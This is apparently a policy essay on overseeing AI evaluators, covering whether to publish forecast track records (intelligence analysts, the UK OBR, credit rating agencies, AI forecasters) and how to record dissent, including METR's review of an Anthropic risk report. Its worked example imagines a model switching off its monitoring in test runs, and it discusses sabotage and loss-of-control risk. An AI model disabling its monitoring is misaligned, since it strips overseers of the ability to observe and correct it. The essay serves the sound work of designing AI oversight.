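An overseer that scores an evaluator's forecasts must also decide whether to publish the scores. Publication might improve the forecasts, because an evaluator that sees its mistakes can correct them, and one that expects an audience may try harder. It might instead lead clients and regulators to trust the evaluators with the best records, without improving anyone's forecasts. It might also do neither. The records of intelligence analysts, budget forecasters, credit rating agencies and AI forecasters offer some evidence, but none comes from an experiment on publication.

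### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did so for a Canadian government unit that assesses foreign developments for senior officials. They examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. For 1,943 of these, the internal version of the report gave a probability on a nine-point scale. One forecast, for instance, gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

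Two experts from outside the division then judged the outcomes. They worked on separate sets of forecasts, apart from 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose. Mandel and Barnes left those out of the main analysis, along with 48 that came from teams or lacked some data, and scored the remaining 1,514.

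The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who knew only how often such events happen. Most of the improvement came from resolution (0.182), and calibration error was only 0.016. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Leaving out vague forecasts could have made them look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes also calculated the score with unclear outcomes included, which gave 0.090. Counting forecasts that used only words such as "could" as 50% gave 0.097.

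The analysts' main error was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were not extreme enough. The best simple correction changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 10% to 0%. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Underconfidence was worse on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

Underconfidence probably does less damage than overconfidence in an intelligence service, but it could be quite damaging in an AI evaluator. In the earlier example, society did better to refuse a model once the risk passed 2.4%. If an evaluator estimated a 10% risk for models that almost never cause harm, all of them would be refused.

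These results do not show that publication works, because the government never published the numbers. Analysts removed them from the finished reports, and the unit had no regular scores to learn from. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did well partly because they had to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and readers. This is a form of accountability, but it involves no public record, and the study had no comparison group of analysts who did not face such questioning.

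The same pressure may explain the underconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident, which leaves decision-makers with less information. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found that the 2,013 it could score were again very well calibrated but underconfident.

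Feedback might not correct it either. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 34 trainee doctors who received feedback were no better at judging their own accuracy across 12 cases than 35 who received none. The feedback group was more underconfident on the cases they had diagnosed correctly, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

### The UK's fiscal watchdog

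The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the British government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances. A 2011 law requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 how accurate the government thought the OBR was, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore cited this duty, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The Treasury gets the final text two working days before publication, enough time to prepare a response but not to negotiate the findings.

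The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion that year, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. Where it can, the OBR divides such gaps into policy changes the government announced after the forecast, differences in economic factors such as inflation and wages, and classification changes, which happen when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector. It calls the remainder a "fiscal forecasting difference", which includes faults in its own models and judgements.

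| Reason for the difference from the March 2024 forecast | Spending | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors | +£18 billion | +£20 billion |
| Policy changes | +£26 billion | +£1 billion |
| Classification changes | +£1 billion | −£1 billion |
| Fiscal forecasting difference | +£19 billion | −£20 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | +£64 billion | −£0.4 billion |

The best argument for scoring a forecast's components separately is the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) forecast of total receipts. It was almost perfect, but only because two errors of about £20 billion cancelled out. Anyone who scored only the total would have concluded that the OBR's tax models were working well.

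The spending column shows why it can be unfair to judge a forecaster by its raw error. The OBR must assume that the government will keep to its stated policy, so it could not have included the £26 billion of later decisions. It would be similarly unfair to judge an AI evaluator by its raw error if it forecast a model's risk and the developer then removed a safeguard.

Separating forecasting mistakes from bad luck is harder, and the four categories don't fully do it. Energy prices had jumped in 2022, well before the March 2024 forecast, but the OBR underestimated how long the resulting inflation would last. The "economic factors" category includes both that mistake and shocks that nobody could have predicted.

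Comparing a forecaster with others helps a little in judging whether its errors were avoidable. Two years ahead, the OBR expected inflation of 0.9% in 2024, while the median outside forecaster expected 2.4% and the outcome was 2.5%. A better forecast was evidently possible, although the OBR notes that the forecasts may have used energy prices from different dates. One year ahead, the OBR expected borrowing of 3.0% of GDP and outside forecasters expected 3.4%, both well below the outcome of 5.2%.

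The reports have changed the OBR's methods. The OBR had assumed that the knock-on effects of energy prices would add another 25% to their direct effect on inflation. A 2023 evaluation concluded that the figure was nearer 50%, and the OBR adjusted its models. The 2026 report finds that the OBR's forecasts of insurance premium tax are consistently too low, and commits the OBR to looking at other ways of forecasting it.

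There is less evidence that better methods produce better forecasts, though they should. The OBR has evaluated its own forecasts for well over a decade, and its two-year inflation forecasts were still less accurate than those of outside forecasters, though they might have been even worse without the evaluations. The evaluations also come late. The full evaluation of the March 2024 forecast came 27 months after the OBR made it. Lessons that late are still useful for a tax system, which changes slowly, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then.

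The press doesn't always read the breakdown. Sledge (2026), in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*, reported the findings for GB News under a headline about an OBR "blunder", although the headline figure included the effect of the government's own later decisions. One article does not show that the public trusts the OBR less, and the government can't easily replace the OBR, because the law makes it the official forecaster. Being candid would be riskier for an AI evaluator whose clients could leave.

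### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are the closest parallel to AI evaluators, since the company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating. A rating is an opinion on how likely the issuer is to repay, and investors rely on it much as the public relies on an evaluator's report that somebody else commissioned.

A 2006 US law required credit rating agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose statistics on their past performance. At first, agencies could choose their own methods, which made comparison difficult. Since 2015 they have had to use a standard table covering periods of one, three and ten years. For each starting grade, the table shows the share of ratings that stayed the same, moved to another grade or ended in default, and the share where the debt was repaid or the agency withdrew its rating. Agencies must also publish the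 histories of individual ratings, with a one-year delay for those that issuers paid for.

The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies requires them to publish default rates for each grade every six months. They also send their data to a public database run by the EU's markets regulator, so investors can compare agencies without relying on how each one presents its own data.

Without the column for withdrawn ratings, a table could understate how many bonds defaulted. Suppose an agency gives 200 bonds the same grade. Over three years, 10 default while the agency is still rating them. It stops rating another 40, and 6 of those default later. A table that left out defaults after withdrawal would show a default rate of 5%, but 8% of the original 200 bonds defaulted. An AI evaluator could make its record look better in the same way by ending an engagement before its forecasts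 came due.

These tables are also a weaker test than a Brier score, because the agencies present their grades mainly as a ranking and do not attach a fixed probability of default to each. If 1% of a grade defaults in a good period and 4% in a recession, the agency can say that its ranking was still correct, and the table can't prove it wrong.

For years before 2008, the large credit rating agencies voluntarily published default studies, and their record on ordinary corporate bonds looked respectable. Investors could learn little from that record about the complicated mortgage securities that the agencies began rating in huge numbers. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

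Having a good record in one line of business evidently did not make the rating agencies careful in another. The effect of the legal duty to disclose is harder to judge, because the duty took effect only in 2007, after the agencies had rated most of the worst securities. AI evaluators could easily repeat the pattern. An evaluator that had accurately forecast which chatbots would leak private data might not know how to forecast the behaviour of autonomous agents, but readers would probably trust those forecasts too.

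After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed credit rating agencies to more lawsuits and tighter supervision, and required fuller disclosure. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law and found no sign that they had become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The data end in 2012, before the standard tables existed, so they are evidence about legal and political pressure more than about the tables. They suggest that agencies under pressure protected themselves by rating more harshly, which resembles the underconfidence of the Canadian analysts.

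Evidence on who gets hired is no more encouraging. Standard & Poor's lost much of its business rating one kind of commercial mortgage security in 2011, after a problem with its rating method became public. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (2020), Baghai and Becker found that it then rated such deals more generously than its rivals and won business back. The damage to its reputation did reduce its business, at least for a while, but it also gave the agency a reason to be more lenient, because the issuers chose who rated their deals and wanted high ratings.

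The three largest credit rating agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings in the United States, so there is little sign that published performance records have substantially changed the market. This doesn't prove that investors ignore the records, because investment rules and habit also help keep the large agencies in place.

### Graded AI forecasts

The published scores in AI so far are for forecasters, who predict how the technology will develop, not for the evaluators who test models. Forecasters can usually publish their work in full, and few depend on a developer for access.

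The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked for predictions of the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's write-up of the survey, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time of writing.

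A reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Luck could explain part of the jump. A model that could solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in 20, and the chance that some model sets a record by luck rises with each model that takes the test. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

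The Forecasting Research Institute's longer record comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

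Other forecasters did better on tests of AI ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Most had some AI experience and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and slightly too high for a programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual). Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected three AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

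Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar threats. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework. An evaluator whose forecasts depend on a developer's own classifications could lose part of its record in the same way.

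The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then, during 2027, becomes far more capable than any human. In early 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It expressed the results as a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means progress was half as fast.

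*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that overall progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on one programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

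The choice of average changes the result considerably. The mean of all the individual predictions would have given a pace of 0.75, and the median 0.84. The group rejected these figures because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, and averaged by category instead. This gave a lower figure, which is somewhat reassuring because it makes the group's own scenario look worse. Even so, the group chose the method after seeing the results, and an outside grader using a method fixed in advance would have been more convincing.

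The scenario's grade also depends on measurements that other people keep revising. For example, the scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably in early 2025. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project (2026), a later METR study made that starting estimate look too high. By late 2025 the speed-up had grown to roughly what the group had originally estimated for the start of the year. The scenario therefore gets a poor grade for progress partly because its starting estimate was wrong. The grade for time horizons was also given before METR corrected its estimates in March.

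This is the clearest case of a record changing a forecast. If progress stayed at 0.65 of the scenario's pace, the period the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group built the scenario partly to allow such adjustments. Nobody can know yet whether the new dates are more accurate than the old ones.

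The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how well calibrated the predictions were. A 48% rate of full hits would be excellent calibration if the report had given each prediction a 50% chance, but very poor if it had given each one 90%.

No AI evaluator appears to publish scored forecasts of its own. METR comes closest, because it collects other people's forecasts and supplies the measurements that settle them. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how far AI might accelerate research and affect society under several hypothetical conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey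 in which people predicted METR's own time-horizon results.

### When a published record had an effect

Published records led to better forecasting methods when forecasters explained their misses and could still use what they learned. The OBR must explain its misses every year, and it forecasts the same taxes and prices again a few months later. The AI Futures Project chose to explain its misses, and its written predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. An evaluator that tests one model for six weeks and then moves to a different kind of risk would have much less use for its old scores. To learn from them, it would need to repeat some questions across models, such as whether a second team can get past the safeguards.

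A published record helps accurate evaluators win work only if the people choosing them want accuracy. Bond issuers mostly wanted high ratings, so Standard & Poor's responded to a public loss of reputation by becoming more lenient. Publishing AI evaluators' records could even help a developer find the one that raises the fewest alarms, as the developer choosing among ten evaluators in the earlier example would otherwise have to guess. This risk is lower if a regulator or an independent fund uses the records to appoint evaluators and ignores the developer's preferences.

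The accuracy pay in Gujarat suggests that scores may not need to be public to affect conduct. The stronger reason to publish evaluators' scores is that outsiders could then check whether the overseer was using them fairly. To allow this check, the record should include every forecast that has come due, as well as unresolved forecasts and engagements that ended early.

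## Recording findings on which evaluators disagree

Scores can show which evaluator was right only after the event, and a regulator or developer usually has to act before then. Evaluators who disagree at that point can publish a single agreed conclusion, either alone or with the views of those who reject it. A conclusion published alone is easier to use, but it can hide a disagreement that would have changed the decision.

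### What counts as a dissenting finding

A dissenting finding is a reasoned conclusion, published with its author's consent, that differs from the main conclusion on the same evidence. Suppose three evaluators read the same logs, which show that a model switched off its monitoring. Two conclude that this was an accident, and the third concludes that it was deliberate. The third evaluator's conclusion is a dissenting finding if it is published with their reasons and consent.

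If all three evaluators agree that they can't tell whether the behavior was deliberate, nobody is dissenting, and the report should state their uncertainty. If the third evaluator read the wrong model's logs, the team should correct the error instead of publishing it as a minority view. If someone gives the third evaluator's notes to a newspaper without permission, that is a leak, and the public may get the conclusion without the reasoning.

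A dissenting finding differs from a separate report by another organisation, which may have seen different evidence. For example, Anthropic (2025) released a report on the risks of its deployed models together with an internal review and an independent review by METR. When two such documents disagree, readers have to work out whether the reviewers knew something the company's staff didn't or judged the same facts differently. Evaluators who dissent from a shared report have seen the same evidence as their colleagues, so they can only have judged it differently.

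### Averaging 2%, 3% and 30%

Suppose three evaluators put the probability of a severe outcome at 2%, 3% and 30%, and a regulator holds back any model with a risk above 10%. If the evaluators have to report one number, the regulator will hold the model back if they report the mean, which is about 12%, but not if they report the median, which is 3%.

| Method | Result | Does the regulator hold the model back? |
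|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | No |
| Average by odds | 6.1% | No |
| Mean | 11.7% | Yes |

Averaging by odds first converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0204, 0.0309 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is 0.0647, which converts back to a probability of 0.0647/1.0647, or 6.1%. This method gives the highest forecast less influence than the mean does. The median gives it hardly any, and would still be 3% if the third evaluator had said 90%.

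None of these methods takes account of why the evaluators disagree. Suppose all three started from the belief that 2% of such models cause severe harm, and each then gathered separate evidence. The evaluator who still says 2% found nothing informative, while the one who says 30% found something alarming. Bayes' rule for combining independent evidence gives

combined odds = (product of the three odds) / (starting odds)².

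The result is a probability of 39%, higher than any of the three forecasts. But if the evaluators all started from 10%, two of them must have found reassuring evidence, and the same formula gives about 2%. If they all read the same logs, the formula doesn't apply, and the third evaluator has either noticed something the others missed or misread the logs.

The regulator should choose an averaging method before it sees any forecasts, because anyone who wanted the model released could otherwise argue for the median afterwards. It should also publish all three numbers with the reasons for each.

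### Dissent in groups that hold different information

Psychologists have studied groups whose members each know something the others don't. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

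No student saw the full list. Each received all the good points of the three weaker candidates but only two of their bad points, so those candidates looked good. Every student also received all of the best candidate's bad points, but most of that candidate's good points were split among the three students. In pretests, 87% of people with full information picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of those with one student's share, so a group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew.

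The experimenters asked the students for their individual preferences, used these to form the groups, and required each group to reach a unanimous decision. They analysed 135 groups.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
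| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while groups that started out unanimous talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one unanimous group, the members only told each other whom they preferred.

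The experimenters could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because the groupings depended on the students' existing preferences. The difference between 7% and 26% only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. An earlier experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. Its divided groups were right 12% of the time and its united groups 24%, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say that its method of creating disagreement did not work well.

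In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. Half the groups in which everyone initially preferred a different candidate made the right choice, compared with 5% of those with a single dissenter and none of those that began unanimous. But when three people prefer three different candidates, one of them must prefer the right one, so the better results could have come from the disagreement, from having a member who was already correct, or both.

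OpenAI's embedded evaluators are in a similar position to these students, since each has its own assignment and sees different material. But the evaluators may be less willing to share what they know, because they compete for funding and access, whereas the students in a successful group all entered the same prize draw. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often have such competing interests.

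These experiments are about disagreement during a discussion, and they don't test whether publishing a dissent afterwards helps. They do suggest that publication could preserve correct views that a group would otherwise lose. In 16 of the 42 groups where one student had preferred the best candidate from the start, the group still unanimously chose somebody else. If those students had kept their original view and been free to record it, readers would have had a reason to re-examine the decision.

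Some evidence also supports requiring written reasons. In the experiment in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, participants who listed and organised all the information about each option were more likely to identify the best and worst options.

### Rules in intelligence, climate science and nuclear safety

US intelligence agencies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US nuclear regulator all have ways of recording disagreement. They differ most in whether anyone has to respond to the disagreement.

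| | US intelligence estimate on Iraq, 2002 | IPCC | US nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may dissent? | An agency | Authors, and governments when they approve a report | Employees and contractors |
| Where does the dissent appear? | In the classified estimate | In the scientific text, or in the record of the meeting if it concerns policy or procedure | In a case file, which the agency may publish |
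| Who must answer? | Nobody | Authors answer reviewers' comments in writing | A senior manager, in writing |
| What protects the dissenter? | The agency's own chain of command | Authors work for other institutions | A ban on reprisals, and confidential filing |

In an October 2002 estimate, most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence for this was not compelling. Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme.

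The classified document included the dissents, but some were easy to miss. The State Department's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa appeared in its comments on another subject, far from the main passage on uranium. The public version named none of the dissenting agencies, so readers could not have known how well qualified some of the doubters were. It also left out the Air Force's dissent on drones. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out both omissions in 2004.

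No agency dissented from the conclusion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that conclusion was wrong too. A lack of dissent is only weak evidence that a finding is correct, especially when everyone relies on the same sources. The estimate also had no place for individual analysts to record disagreement with their own agency.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its authors work by reasoned agreement instead of voting, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). When they can't agree, they can describe alternative interpretations and express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. The IPCC's procedures also require lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

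In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to play down some uncertainties. That year's IPCC report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the IPCC considered too poorly understood to estimate. The report disclosed the omission, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

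The IPCC's 2021 report handled this better. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise of up to about one metre under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. AI evaluators could easily repeat the 2007 mistake. If a panel agrees only about dangers for which good tests exist, its headline figure will leave out the others, and readers may assume that the omitted dangers are small.

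**The nuclear regulator.** A 2023 directive of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the most complete procedure of the three. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". They normally have to discuss the matter with managers first. The written opinion has to explain how their view differs from the agency's, what could happen if the agency does not adopt it, and what the agency could do instead.

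A panel, usually of three people, reviews the dissenting opinion. The dissenter can nominate candidates, one of whom normally gets a seat, and the agency tries to leave out anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel and the dissenter first agree on a summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker version of the complaint. The panel is not supposed to consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives.

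The panel's report does not bind the senior manager who decides, but the manager must give reasons detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to its commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal, which is a poor precedent for AI evaluation, where outside specialists do much of the work.

The file is published only if the dissenter requests it and managers agree to release it, and managers also decide what to redact. According to the NRC's summary of the two procedures, a companion procedure called non-concurrence covers documents that are still in draft. In one NRC paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, the staff told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view raised through non-concurrence, so the commissioners knew about the disagreement before making their decision.

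The directive forbids reprisals and tells managers not to mark people down in performance reviews for dissenting. Someone who wants to keep their identity confidential can ask a manager to file the opinion for them, although a freedom-of-information request might still reveal it. Such rules don't remove the fear of speaking up. The NRC revised the directive partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and their chilling effect at the agency.

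Confidentiality would protect an AI evaluator's staff even less. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and their colleagues could probably guess which of them wrote a dissent. A ban on reprisals would have to cover both the evaluator, which employs the dissenter, and the developer, which could ask for that person's removal. The contract should also give dissents the same publication rights as the main report. Otherwise a developer with a right to redact could remove only the dissenter's evidence.

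The NRC's procedure was also slow. The agency aimed to decide each case within 135 business days, more than six months, and sometimes missed that target. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March the agency cut the target to 11 to 21 business days. It now ranks each case by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees staff from other work until they finish the case. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, said many past cases were "not all that safety significant".

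The ranking is sensible. After a workshop with former commissioners and staff, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, also argued that the NRC should hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. But the NRC has little evidence yet that it can be both fast and thorough. It had tried the new approach on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average compared with 59 historically. It had not tried the approach on a differing professional opinion. Under the 2023 directive, the panel alone had 75 business days to write its report on one.

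The two procedures together handle at most about ten cases a year, out of thousands of decisions, so a right to dissent need not overwhelm an organisation. But even 11 business days is longer than the four business days SecureBio had to test Astra. An AI evaluator would do better to publish a short dissent with the main report, with the formal response to follow.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

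Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

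METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey of 16 employees did not adequately support the conclusion. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a probability below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether they all put the chance at 45% or at 1%. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, which may have encouraged them to play down what the model could do.

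Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

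METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up can bias a survey if it goes only to people who gave worrying answers, because nobody asks the others whether they misread the question. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card. Its risk report could have included them too, along with each person's reasons for changing their mind.

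METR also objected to a step in the argument that did not involve the survey. Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not *fully* automate AI research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Judges call an opinion that reaches the same result for different reasons a concurrence. Under the definition used here, METR's review is a separate report by another body, but its format would suit a dissent. METR gave the main claims separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and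 its own agreement. It also graded each objection by whether it threatened the overall conclusion, and found that none did.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the finished review. The original assessed Anthropic's report as it then stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would explain the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped the two objections that these corrections would resolve. METR (2026) published both versions in May and advised readers to use the original. Anthropic had not yet published its corrections.

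METR (2026) had earlier published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see which objections the developer addressed and what the evaluator thought beforehand. If METR had published only the updated version, Anthropic would have received credit for corrections it had not yet made.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, since METR was still piloting the process. It did not use the veto and made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR's later agreement with Anthropic removed the veto.

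Anthropic was expected to fix two problems, but the arrangement still gave METR no right to a response on the rest. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could press for answers. It can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Minority views on AI panels

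The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises research on AI risks for governments. The first full edition, from 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bommasani considers it the best summary of the evidence available, but points out that it is meant to identify existing consensus, not to create it.

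The report therefore has little need to force agreement, and it often describes disagreement openly. For instance, the 2025 edition says that some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but worry about how severe it would be. This is much better than reporting an average view. But readers don't learn how many experts hold each view or who they are, so they can't tell whether one expert is sceptical or half the field is.

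The 2024 interim edition also had a section for differing views, in which one adviser objected that its language made the outlook for humanity seem bleak. That objection was about tone, and a similar section would be more useful for recording disagreement about the main technical conclusions.

The EU's scientific panel influences decisions more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, this group of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that may pose serious risks. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons for sending it. The Act does not list minority views among the required contents, but the panel may add any other information it considers relevant, which could include them.

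The more important case may be an alert that the panel decides not to send. If 12 members of a 25-person panel wanted to warn the AI Office and 13 did not, a simple majority vote would produce no alert and possibly no public sign that anyone was worried. A rule on dissent should therefore also cover decisions to do nothing.

### Objections to publishing dissent

One worry is that published dissents let interested parties quote whichever evaluator supports their position. A developer could quote the only evaluator who thought its model was safe, and a campaign group could quote the only one who predicted disaster. With enough evaluators, at least one will usually write a dissent that suits each side. If each of ten has an independent 10% chance of writing a mistaken dissent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will.

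Recorded dissent can be quoted selectively, which is a real cost, but suppressing dissent doesn't prevent selective quotation. In 2002 US officials presented the majority's view of Iraq to the public while leaving out much of the disagreement. When both views appear in the same document, readers can at least see what somebody has omitted. Evaluators can make misuse harder by stating each view and the number of people who support it in the same sentence.

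Another objection is that publication gives weak arguments the same standing as strong ones. It needn't, if the dissenter has to meet the same standard of evidence as the majority. In the example of the three evaluators, the published finding might read:

> Two of the three evaluators put the probability of a severe outcome at 2% and 3%. The third puts it at 30%, because the model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 200 runs and a software fault explains only two of them. The third evaluator would lower its estimate below 5% if the fault were repaired and a repeat of the test produced no such runs. The developer will respond by 1 June.

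A reader can check this claim. A dissenter who could say only that the model "felt dangerous" would have nothing to write in the second sentence. Asking what would change the dissenter's mind is especially helpful, because everyone then knows which test to run next.

Reporting how many evaluators support a finding is useful but can mislead. In the experiment on choosing a pilot, many groups had two members who preferred a wrong candidate and one who preferred the right one, so a vote would have picked the wrong pilot. Eight evaluators who all relied on the same faulty log provide little more support than one. The report should therefore state whether the members of the majority ran separate tests. An overseer can discourage evaluators from filing pessimistic dissents just in case by scoring the forecasts in dissents like any others.

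The strongest practical objection to recording dissent is that it leaves decision-makers without an answer. A regulator has to either release the model or hold it back, even when evaluators disagree. The NRC deals with this by letting people disagree but giving the decision to a named manager. Dissenters still have to carry out any work the decision involves.

A regulator who knows about a dissent can also make a better decision than one who sees only an average. Suppose holding back a safe model costs $100 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $900 million, which is consistent with the 10% threshold. The regulator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the third evaluator is right and the risk is 30%, and that otherwise the risk is 2.5%, midway between the other two forecasts. The overall risk is 11.7%, the same as the mean of the three forecasts, so the regulator holds the model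 back at an expected cost of about $88 million.

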